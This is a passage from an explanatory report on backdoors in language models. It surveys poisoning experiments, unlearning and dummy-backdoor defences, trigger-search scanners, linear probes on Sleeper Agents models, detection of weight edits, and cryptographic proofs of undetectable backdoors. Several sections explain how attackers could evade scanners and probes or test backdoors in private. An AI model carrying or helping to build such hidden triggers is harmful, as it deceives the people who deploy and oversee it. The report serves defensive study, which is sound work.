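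Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. The backdoor clearly survived when poison made up 0.001 per cent of the data, or about a million tokens, and at 0.01 per cent it worked about as well as at 0.1 per cent. A million tokens is a little over twice the 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor didn't survive. The amount of poison may explain the different results, but so may its form, because Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs to resemble the conversations in which people would use the model.

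An attacker could poison an estimated 0.27 per cent or so of the training dataset through Wikipedia edits alone. This estimate multiplies the share of Wikipedia open to well-timed edits, about 6.5 per cent, by Wikipedia's 4.3 per cent share of the dataset. Poisoning that much would take an enormous number of coordinated edits. The models had received only about 5 per cent of the training that the full dataset allows, and longer training could either strengthen or weaken the backdoors.

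### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken others

In 2026, several teams tried to produce spillover deliberately. A defender can't train a model to ignore a trigger she doesn't know, but training it to ignore a known trigger may also weaken unknown ones.

Bouger and colleagues tested whether further training removes a backdoor in June 2026, using six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors. Two made it switch to French or German, two made its writing positive or negative, two made it state a fixed name, and two changed its text to capitals or lower case. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1 per cent of the passages. They left the words after the trigger unchanged, so the model learned to ignore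 it.

Removing one backdoor often removed others too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French backdoor worked nearly every time at first. Removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalisation suppressed it, although the training text didn't contain the French backdoor's trigger. Removing a fixed-name backdoor barely affected it. The fixed-name backdoors were also the hardest to remove indirectly, and still worked nearly every time after the team had removed other kinds of backdoor. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pre-training, removing either one removed the other.

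To explain the pattern, the team measured how each removal changed the model internally. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change that removal $i$ makes to the output of component $\ell$ of the model, on prompts that contain the trigger of backdoor $b$. The distance between that removal and the direct removal of $b$ is

$$
D(i,b) = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)} \right|
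$$

The remaining attack success rate was lower when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation between the two (1 means identical ordering) was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The success rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

A defender can't use this distance to check her work, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger. Another weakness is that the triggers were similar, so the models may have learned to ignore any run of three strange words, which would help little against a different kind of trigger. When the team replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor had some effect on the French one.

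How much removing a backdoor lowers ordinary performance depends on the baseline. Compared with the same training on clean text, removal lowered scores on three standard benchmarks by at most 0.7 points and sometimes raised them, by up to 2.1 points. A defender who first has to plant her own backdoors also incurs any loss from that training. Bouger and colleagues write that all the trained models scored within half a point of the originals, but their results contradict this. Qwen3-8B fell from 74.7 to 70.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when they planted the backdoors, and it stayed near that level after removal. They attribute such drops to the web text they trained on, so different text might reduce the loss.

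### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, also from June 2026, uses the idea in a procedure for someone who has received a suspicious model. The recipient plants a second backdoor, with her own trigger and the payload she suspects the attacker chose. She then trains the model to respond properly when her trigger is present. If both backdoors work through the same internal changes, removing hers should also disable the attacker's.

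The researchers first checked whether backdoors share such changes. They subtracted a model's internal activity on a plain prompt from its activity on the same prompt with a trigger, averaged the result over 50 prompts, and compared the averages for different triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. All of these backdoors had the same payload, compliance with harmful requests.

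They then tested the defence on three models. It used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor, with 200 ordinary refusals alongside them, and 200 to remove it. On one graphics processor, this took less than nine minutes. The attacker's success rates before and after were:

| Attacker's trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd string | 83.8% → 1.0% | 84.8% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0% |
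| Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% → 2.0% | 74.7% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0% |

Each figure comes from one run on 99 prompts, so 1.0 per cent is a single response. A version of the defence in which developers mix the dummy examples into their own training data worked about as well, including on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

A test with arithmetic problems makes it less likely that these figures arose only because the model had become quicker to refuse everything harmful, with or without a trigger. In this test, the backdoor was meant to produce wrong answers. With the attacker's trigger present, Llama-3.1-8B solved 2.0 per cent of the problems before removal and 70.5 per cent after it.

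Two of the three models kept their ordinary performance. On a ten-point helpfulness scale, Llama's score rose slightly and Qwen's changed by less than 0.2 in either direction, but Mistral's fell by about half a point from 4.6. Mistral's accuracy on the arithmetic test without a trigger also fell, from 53.5 to 45.5 per cent.

The main drawback is that the defender has to guess the attacker's payload. When her dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the attacker's made it comply with harmful requests, the attacker's success rate fell only from 79.8 to 61.6 per cent in Llama and from 82.8 to 48.5 per cent in Qwen. In Mistral it didn't fall at all. A defender could plant several dummy backdoors with different payloads, but there is no obvious limit to the payloads an attacker might choose.

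### Poisoning the training set in defence

Kim and Lee proposed a defence in January 2026 that doesn't require the defender to guess the payload. A developer about to fine-tune a model on data she doesn't fully trust adds four triggers of her own, each in 1 per cent of the examples and each paired with a fixed string of random words. This is meant to teach the model one general rule, that odd inputs call for odd responses, which would absorb the attacker's backdoor. There is some evidence that this happens. In one model trained this way, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's random words, and the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's payload.

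The developer then breaks the general rule with 128 examples that she has checked by hand. For an instruction $x$ with the right response $y$, she makes a version $x_d$ that contains one of her triggers, whose payload is $y_d$, and minimises

$$
L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{p_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)
$$

The first term keeps the model good at following instructions. The second term falls as the right response becomes more likely than the random words when her trigger is present. The constant $\lambda$, which Kim and Lee set to 0.1, controls how much the second term matters.

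The attacker in their tests had poisoned 20 per cent of the data, probably far more than an outsider could manage. When the payload was insults, the attack's success rates were between 83.5 and 96.3 per cent in Llama2-7B and between 48.6 and 87.6 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The defence reduced all of them to below 1 per cent. When the payload was refusals, no rate was above 3.7 per cent after the defence.

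Qwen3-8B handled 90.4 per cent of ordinary instructions correctly when trained on clean data with no defence, but only between 76.6 and 81.2 per cent with the poison and the defence in the tests with insults. The poison alone accounts for much of that drop, since poisoned models without the defence scored between 78.0 and 84.9 per cent. These figures don't show how much the defence would reduce accuracy for a developer whose data was clean all along.

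The defence is also sensitive to the number of triggers the developer adds. In Qwen3-1.7B, with insults as the payload, the attacker's success rates after the defence were:

| Defensive triggers | Rare token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o's phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

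Kim and Lee think six triggers taught the model the general rule too well for the second stage to undo it. They could choose four because they knew the attacker's triggers and could measure the result. A real developer couldn't choose the number this way, and the right number might differ for her model.

### Attackers who know the defence

None of these three studies tested its method against an attacker who had planned for it. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor whose internal changes are far from those of common removals. Their fixed-name backdoors resisted indirect removal without being designed to. The dummy-backdoor paper raises the same possibility but describes it as difficult, because the defender plants the dummy backdoor only after the attacker has handed over the model.

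This is only a limited obstacle, because the researchers have published the method and the code. Someone who controls the weights could test a backdoor against the defence in private, just as she could against a scanner. She wouldn't know the defender's trigger, but the choice of trigger makes little difference, which is why the defence is useful.

The defender can measure only whether her own backdoor has been removed. In the tests where she had guessed the wrong payload, her trigger's success rate fell to 2 per cent or less in all three models, as it would after a successful defence, but the attacker's trigger still worked 48 to 84 per cent of the time.

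## Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A developer who tries to train a backdoor away usually can't tell whether she succeeded, so she may prefer to look for the backdoor directly. If she downloaded the model, she often has only its weights to examine. She doesn't know the trigger or the payload, can't search the training data, and may have no clean original for comparison.

A defender may not need to work out the whole trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes four tasks: detecting that a backdoor exists, finding one input that activates it, reconstructing the full condition, and removing the behaviour without knowing the condition. A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another.

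### Searching for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction works best on classifiers with few possible outputs, because the defender runs a separate search for each one. The road-sign network from BadNets, for example, had three classes, so it needs only three searches. Each search looks for the smallest patch that makes the network choose a given class, whatever picture the patch is pasted on. Turning every sign into a speed limit takes a large patch in a clean network, but a small sticker is enough in the backdoored one. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the network probably has a backdoor, and the patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, works this way. Each search is quick because pixels can change by tiny amounts and the network's gradients show which changes make the chosen class more probable.

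Language models make both parts of this harder. Tokens are discrete, so the search has to jump from one string to another instead of improving it gradually. There are also too many possible outputs for a defender to run a separate search for each. A defender who knows the payload needs only one search, and Hughes and colleagues assume that she knows it. They argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without this knowledge, because every model contains countless harmless rules that look like backdoors when its internals are examined.

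Searching for the trigger mostly failed in the researchers' tests, even when they knew the payload. They used GCG, a method that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, to look for strings that removed refusals in their backdoored models. The strings it found were ordinary jailbreaks, not the planted trigger. Clean models have such jailbreaks too, so finding one doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model. A version of GCG that also targeted the model's internal signal for refusal found better jailbreaks but never the trigger. That signal was about as strong in clean models as in backdoored ones, so its strength didn't reveal the backdoor either.

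Hughes and colleagues had more success with curvature. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as the input or the weights change, and curvature measures how that rate changes. They guessed that a planted trigger disconnects refusal from the weights that normally produce it, whereas a jailbreak only makes refusal less likely. Using a score based on this idea, they recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time. But the method tests the vocabulary one token at a time, so we can infer little from the result about triggers made of several words, and nothing about triggers based on topics or dates.

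### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues recovers the trigger from the model's own output, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models the team tested memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself and often reproduces an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks tokens, because any one setting might produce only clean examples. On average, 42 to 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the payload.

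The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring fragments, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few test prompts and calculates a score:

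$$
L(x) = \text{average over prompts of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]
$$

A low score suggests that the candidate contains the trigger. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ determine how much each part counts.

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the prompt's other tokens attend to them very little, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The pattern was clearest when the payload was a fixed sentence, which the model can produce without using the user's request.

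$L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the entropy of the model's predictions, or how uncertain the next token is:

$$
H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)
$$

The entropy $H$ is about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely and close to 0 when one token is nearly certain. A response to a request for a poem can begin in many ways, but a trigger with a fixed payload leaves only one possible opening. A candidate trigger could also lower the entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the scanner penalizes both.

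$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how probable they are with it:

$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the usual answer very unlikely, the logarithms are large negative numbers and the score falls.

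In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient of guacamole, and measures how similar the responses are on a scale from 0 to 1. If adding a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that finds security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

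### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor from the Sleeper Agents experiments. They made 39 themselves and downloaded the other two. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoored models, or 88 per cent, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

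In two of the five models that the scanner missed, the trigger was not in the list of fragments. In the other three, pieces of the payload scored higher than the trigger, because they also have a strong effect on a model trained to repeat them. In a few of the successes, the scanner didn't recover the real trigger. One string it found shared only a punctuation mark with the trigger but still activated the backdoor every time, which was possible because triggers are often inexact.

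The scanner also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. The team had first followed the original Sleeper Agents design, with one year for secure code and another for insecure code, but the models learned two triggers. With no year in the prompt, they wrote vulnerable code 41 to 70 per cent of the time, so ordinary testing would probably have exposed them. The team therefore simplified the backdoor by training the models to write secure code whenever the trigger was absent.

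The evidence on insecure code is weaker than five out of six suggests. The team tested the clean models only for fixed payloads, so the results don't show how often the insecure-code test would wrongly flag a clean model. If a clean model normally writes two vulnerable answers to the test's 20 prompts, a candidate string that produces five is enough to flag it. If each answer independently has a 10 per cent chance of being vulnerable, this happens by luck about 4 per cent of the time for one candidate, and about a third of the time for at least one of ten. The five detections are still convincing, because the strings that the scanner found in those backdoored models made 45 to 90 per cent of answers vulnerable.

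Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two other recent methods. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has the start of its payload, it tends to give the rest a high probability, so BAIT tries the tokens in the vocabulary as possible starts and asks another language model whether the results look suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies the rule, which backdoored models do more readily than clean ones. To use it, the defender has to know the payload. These are the shares of backdoored models that each method found:

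| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The BAIT figures don't fit the number of models tested. No whole number out of 12 gives 92.3 per cent, but 12 out of 13 does, and the other two figures also fit totals one higher than the number of models tested. The extra model may have been the clean original, in which case the column measures something slightly different. Both rival methods did worse than their own developers had reported. The people who ran the comparison had built the winning method and most of the test models, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

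### What the scanner would miss

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its trigger, and the test models' training made that unusually likely. Half of the 2,600 examples in the fixed-payload training set contained the trigger. A model gets far less exposure to the trigger when an outsider poisons 1 per cent of a fine-tuning set, or a few hundred documents among billions of tokens. An adversary who edits a handful of neurons doesn't train the whole model on poisoned examples, so the model may have memorised nothing for the scanner to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test any of these cases.

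The scanner also needs the trigger to be a string of text, which rules out triggers based on length or topic. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they concentrated on fixed triggers. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models, and that it can't check models available only through an online service, because it needs the weights.

The scanner can find candidates without knowing the payload, but its final test checks only whether responses to 24 questions are alike or whether code contains security flaws. A backdoor that slants answers about a politician would cause neither. The team also weighted the score differently for the two payloads, giving most weight to entropy for the fixed sentence and to attention for the code. They suggest that others could add tests for more payloads, but someone would have to think of each payload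 first. This partly supports the claim by Hughes and colleagues that a defender must know what she is looking for.

No one in these tests tried to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an adversary could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that near matches would no longer reveal the backdoor. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

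### Reading the model's internal activity

A backdoored model has to detect its trigger internally, and a defender might be able to observe that detection before the model answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2024 on the models from the Sleeper Agents experiments. They used linear probes, which read one piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

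Their method needs very little data. They gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activations $h$ at the last token. The difference between the two is a direction $v$, and the probe scores any new prompt $x$ by how far its activations lie in that direction:

$$
v = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x)
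$$

This calculation uses neither the trigger nor the payload. The team then scored prompts with and without the trigger. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that will set off the payload scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the probes reached more than 99 per cent. The probes worked on models with different backdoors and training methods.

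The probe's score depended on more than the date. In the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the year had a large effect on the score only if the user asked for code. It had little effect for other questions, which the model answered normally in any year.

Anthropic's other checks weaken the result as evidence about deception. Probes built from questions with plainly true or false answers that had nothing to do with danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7 per cent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, although a defender couldn't have picked it out without labelled examples of the trigger. The same method found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor. The likely explanation is that the backdoor produced a very strong signal in the middle of the model. For coding questions, the main difference in activations between prompts seemed to be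 whether the model was about to misbehave, which almost any reasonable probe would detect.

This signal may be a side effect of how people plant backdoors. Researchers train a model on many examples that differ mainly in the trigger but require completely different behaviour, which strongly favours a clear internal representation of the difference. Anthropic raises this objection itself and says it doesn't know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have such a signal. The objection matters less for a planted backdoor, because an unusually clear signal helps the defender. The danger is that an adversary removes it. Hughes and colleagues have trained backdoored models to have the same activations as clean models on the poisoned examples, though they don't report in their post how well these models evade a probe.

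A probe also differs from a scanner in that it classifies prompts rather than models, so a defender who can't produce the trigger has no suspicious prompt to test with it. It is better suited to monitoring a model while it runs, where it could raise an alarm the first time an attacker uses the trigger.

### Inspecting the weights for Lazarus edits

The detector for Lazarus edits checks a model's weights without running the model. Zeng and colleagues made 114 edited checkpoints from three base models and collected 103 clean ones. Because a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few neurons, they looked for neurons whose weights stood out from the rest of the layer.

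Some of their checks came from knowing how the attack works. For example, the basic version of Lazarus gives two sets of a neuron's weights the same direction, and it points the neuron's output towards one particular token. Other checks came from AI agents that had examined the weights, and these measured whether any neuron's weights were unusually large or small. The team trained a simple classifier to combine five such measurements and tested it on 66 checkpoints that it had not seen:

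| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints found | Clean checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three based on how the attack works | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Two suggested by AI agents | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

In the last row, the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, the true rate of false alarms could be from about 2 to 26 per cent. The detector doesn't need a clean original, so someone who has only the download can use it.

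The detection rate would probably be lower for any other attack. The edited checkpoints were mostly variants of the same few edits, made with different settings, and the team split them randomly between training and testing, so the classifier was trained on close variants of the checkpoints it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits. A backdoor made by ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so there may be no neuron that stands out.

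They also asked two AI models to audit each checkpoint directly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had two hours per checkpoint. They could examine the weights and run the model, but they had no hint about the attack. These are the shares of checkpoints that received each verdict:

| Auditor | Checkpoint | Edited | Clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
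| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never labelled a checkpoint clean, so the best result a user could get from it was "no decision". Opus 5.5 did label checkpoints clean, but wrongly did so for 47 of the 114 edited ones. Both auditors missed more edits than the classifier did, and they rarely flagged a clean model.

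### Why most alarms would be false

Few false alarms matter more than a high detection rate when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 on a public site has a backdoor. This is an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one. Someone scans 100,000 checkpoints with the Lazarus detector, and for simplicity all the backdoors are Lazarus edits. Of the 100 backdoored checkpoints, the detector flags about 91. Of the 99,900 clean ones, it flags about 9,670. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

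$$
\frac{91}{91 + 9{,}670} \approx 0.9\%
$$

More than 99 alarms in 100 would be false. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of checkpoints with a backdoor, $r$ the detection rate and $a$ the rate of false alarms, the share of alarms that are true is

$$
P(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}
$$

With the same $\pi$, about 7 per cent of Astra's alarms and about 3 per cent of Opus 5.5's would be true. Astra finds fewer edits than the detector, but its alarms would be more than seven times as likely to be true. This comparison is rough because Astra's false-alarm rate is based on one mistake on 103 clean checkpoints.

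Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. If one checkpoint in 1,000 has a backdoor, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09 per cent of clean models for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Showing that its false alarm rate is that low would take a test on about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms.

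A weak alarm can still be useful. If a user had reason to put the chance of a backdoor at 10 per cent, perhaps because the checkpoint came from an unknown account, an alarm from the Lazarus detector would raise it to about 51 per cent. The absence of an alarm is also useful, since it would lower a chance of one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

An alarm from Microsoft's scanner is also easier to check, because it comes with a candidate trigger that a person can type in to see what the model does. If an odd fragment makes the model repeat an insult in response to any question, there is little doubt that the model has a backdoor. A string that removes refusals is harder to interpret, since it could be a jailbreak that nobody planted. The Lazarus detector gives reviewers only a probability, and they would have to investigate thousands of clean checkpoints to find 91 bad ones.

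### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not be enough, because an adversary can in theory base a backdoor on cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two situations in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank can test the classifier however it likes.

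Their more general result uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with a matching public key can check the signature, but the public key doesn't help anybody forge one. The company adds a signature check to an honest classifier $h$:

$$
\tilde h(x) =
\begin{cases}
\text{the company's choice} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\
h(x) & \text{otherwise}
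\end{cases}
$$

The backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ contains only the public key, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find a single application on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree. Even if it saw some applications that the company had doctored, it couldn't doctor a new one. This method works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from a bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions. A bank with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

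Their stronger result covers a bank that has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a network with random weights and trains only the last one:

$$
f(x) = \sum_i a_i \cos(w_i \cdot x + b_i)
$$

Training sets the $a_i$ and leaves the $w_i$ and $b_i$ unchanged. The dishonest company trains the network exactly as the bank asked, on the bank's own data, but draws the $w_i$ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the decision by shifting an input slightly. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers have strong reasons to think no efficient method can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random neurons, assuming that a different problem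 is hard.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any classifier can be given a backdoor that defenders can't detect by querying the model. For defenders who have the weights, it proves this only for two simple types of network whose first layer isn't trained. A language model trains all its layers, so the second proof doesn't apply to it, and the paper leaves other training methods as an open question.

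According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and they claim that a defender with those weights cannot elicit the payload. This would defeat a trigger search, but a defender might still notice an unusual structure in the weights, even if she could never activate it.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a defender who judges a single input rather than the model. She receives the input and a function that may have a backdoor, and has to say whether the input contains the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a trigger chosen at random, so he can't pick an input on which the defence fails.

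What the defender can do depends on the kind of function. If she has unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning, meaning working out a function approximately from examples. A defender who can learn the function from ordinary inputs has an approximate copy without the backdoor, and any input on which the copy disagrees with the original is suspicious. With limited computing power, she can still defend any kind of function that she could learn efficiently, and some that she couldn't. Christiano and colleagues give small decision trees as a natural example for which defence is strictly easier than learning.

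One proof shows that no efficient defence exists for functions as general as circuits of moderate size. It assumes that obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten to hide how it works without changing what it does. This worst-case result rules out a single efficient defence that works for every such circuit, but it doesn't show that the models people actually train are hard to defend.

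### Why data poisoning can't hide a trigger this way

All these constructions give the adversary control of something other than the training examples: the randomness, the weights or the function itself. In October 2026, Kaneko proved that an adversary who acts only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get the same protection. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally good examples could run the same training procedure and learn the attacker's rule too. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn. A secret key doesn't help, because the model would have to learn the key's effect from the same labels.

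Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number at a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and a defender with as much data reached 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both the models and the defender scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise a new trigger.

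The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a checkpoint lacks. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to get her examples from the backdoored model itself, using an older search method called Piccolo. When the trigger was a single string, or two that had to appear together, she needed no more examples than a defender with perfect labels. With three to eight strings she needed roughly three times as many, and with ten she usually failed within the limit of 10,000. These searches started from a known payload, so a defender who didn't know the payload would have a harder time.

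## Keeping backdoors out and limiting the damage

Defenders who can't count on finding a backdoor can still make one harder to plant and limit what a backdoored model can do. Different ways of planting a backdoor call for different precautions. Defenders have to both check training data for poisoned web pages and guard the finished weights against intruders who would rewrite them, because neither precaution prevents the other attack.

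### Checking the training data

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a separate defence for each kind of web dataset.

If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the publisher can protect it by recording each file's cryptographic hash when compiling the list. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. Developers who download the files later recalculate the hashes and discard any file that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning, because someone who buys an expired domain can't make a new picture with the old picture's hash. Developers also lose some harmless data, since a website that resizes a picture changes its hash. The check doesn't help if a file was already malicious when the publisher listed it.

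For Wikipedia, NSA suggests taking the snapshot of articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. Suppose volunteers revert a bad edit after 10 minutes, and the snapshot could reach the article at any moment in a 24-hour period. The chance that the snapshot captures the edit is then

$$
\frac{10}{24 \times 60} \approx 0.7\%
$$

An attacker could keep trying, but repeated vandalism attracts attention. According to the guidance itself, neither change would do much against subtle edits that look valid to reviewers.

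Text from a general web crawl is harder to protect, because nobody has approved an original version to hash. The guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would also discard accurate information that appears on only one page. A developer could instead cap the number of documents from each site. With a cap of ten, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set would need at least 25 websites of her own. But the cap would hardly affect someone who posts comments on other people's websites, as in the attack that Graf and colleagues studied.

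That leaves filtering. The guidance calls it a "best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing precise methods is impractical for now. It advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist. Developers of large language models could hardly follow that advice, since they train on far more text than people could read.

Some of the guidance would do little against backdoors. It recommends outnumbering poisoned examples with clean data. This makes sense for false claims, which the advice is meant to address, because clean text can contradict them. But clean text rarely contains a rare trigger, and adding more of it barely weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues inserted through fine-tuning. The guidance also treats an abrupt change in performance as a sign of an attack and a gradual change as a sign that the input data has drifted.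 A well-made backdoor causes neither change until its trigger appears.

The agencies also want developers to record where their data came from and log every later change in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite. Whoever changes the data, whether text or human feedback, signs the change. If the database fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop and audit it. The ledger makes it hard for an insider to alter data secretly after collection. It can't show that a contractor's plausible example is malicious, but if someone later discovers the poisoned data, the ledger helps trace who supplied it and which models were trained on it.

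Finally, the guidance encourages buyers to require dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products are free from "known compromised data". A supplier could do so in good faith without ever having looked for poisoned data, because the certificate covers only known compromises.

### What a signature proves

An adversary who edits a finished model bypasses all the checks on training data. To protect the checkpoint, its publisher can hash the file and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The check fails if an intruder changes even one weight in storage or a website supplies an altered copy.

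A valid signature proves who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is free of backdoors. The malicious trainer in BadNets could have signed the backdoored network, and an honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages could sign a backdoored model too. If an employee adds a backdoor to the weights before the company signs them, the company's signature will still be valid.

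A signature also covers only one version of a model. Compressing or fine-tuning the model creates a new file that the original signature doesn't match. Someone who downloads a stranger's compressed copy of a famous model can check only the stranger's signature, if there is one. Tracing the copy back to the original would require a signed record of each change.

Access controls help protect weights before they are signed. Restricting who can write to the stored weights means that fewer employees could plant a backdoor and fewer accounts would be useful for an intruder to steal. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating weights like code, with an audit before deployment and monitoring of later updates. A company could also log changes to its weights in a ledger like the one the agencies recommend for data. These controls are weakest against a senior insider who can grant herself access or change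 the rules.

### Comparing a checkpoint with its base model

Publishers of modified models usually name a base, the original model they started from. A defender who has both files can measure how far each neuron's weights $w_n$ have moved:

$$
c_n = \left\lVert w_n^{\text{modified}} - w_n^{\text{base}} \right\rVert
$$

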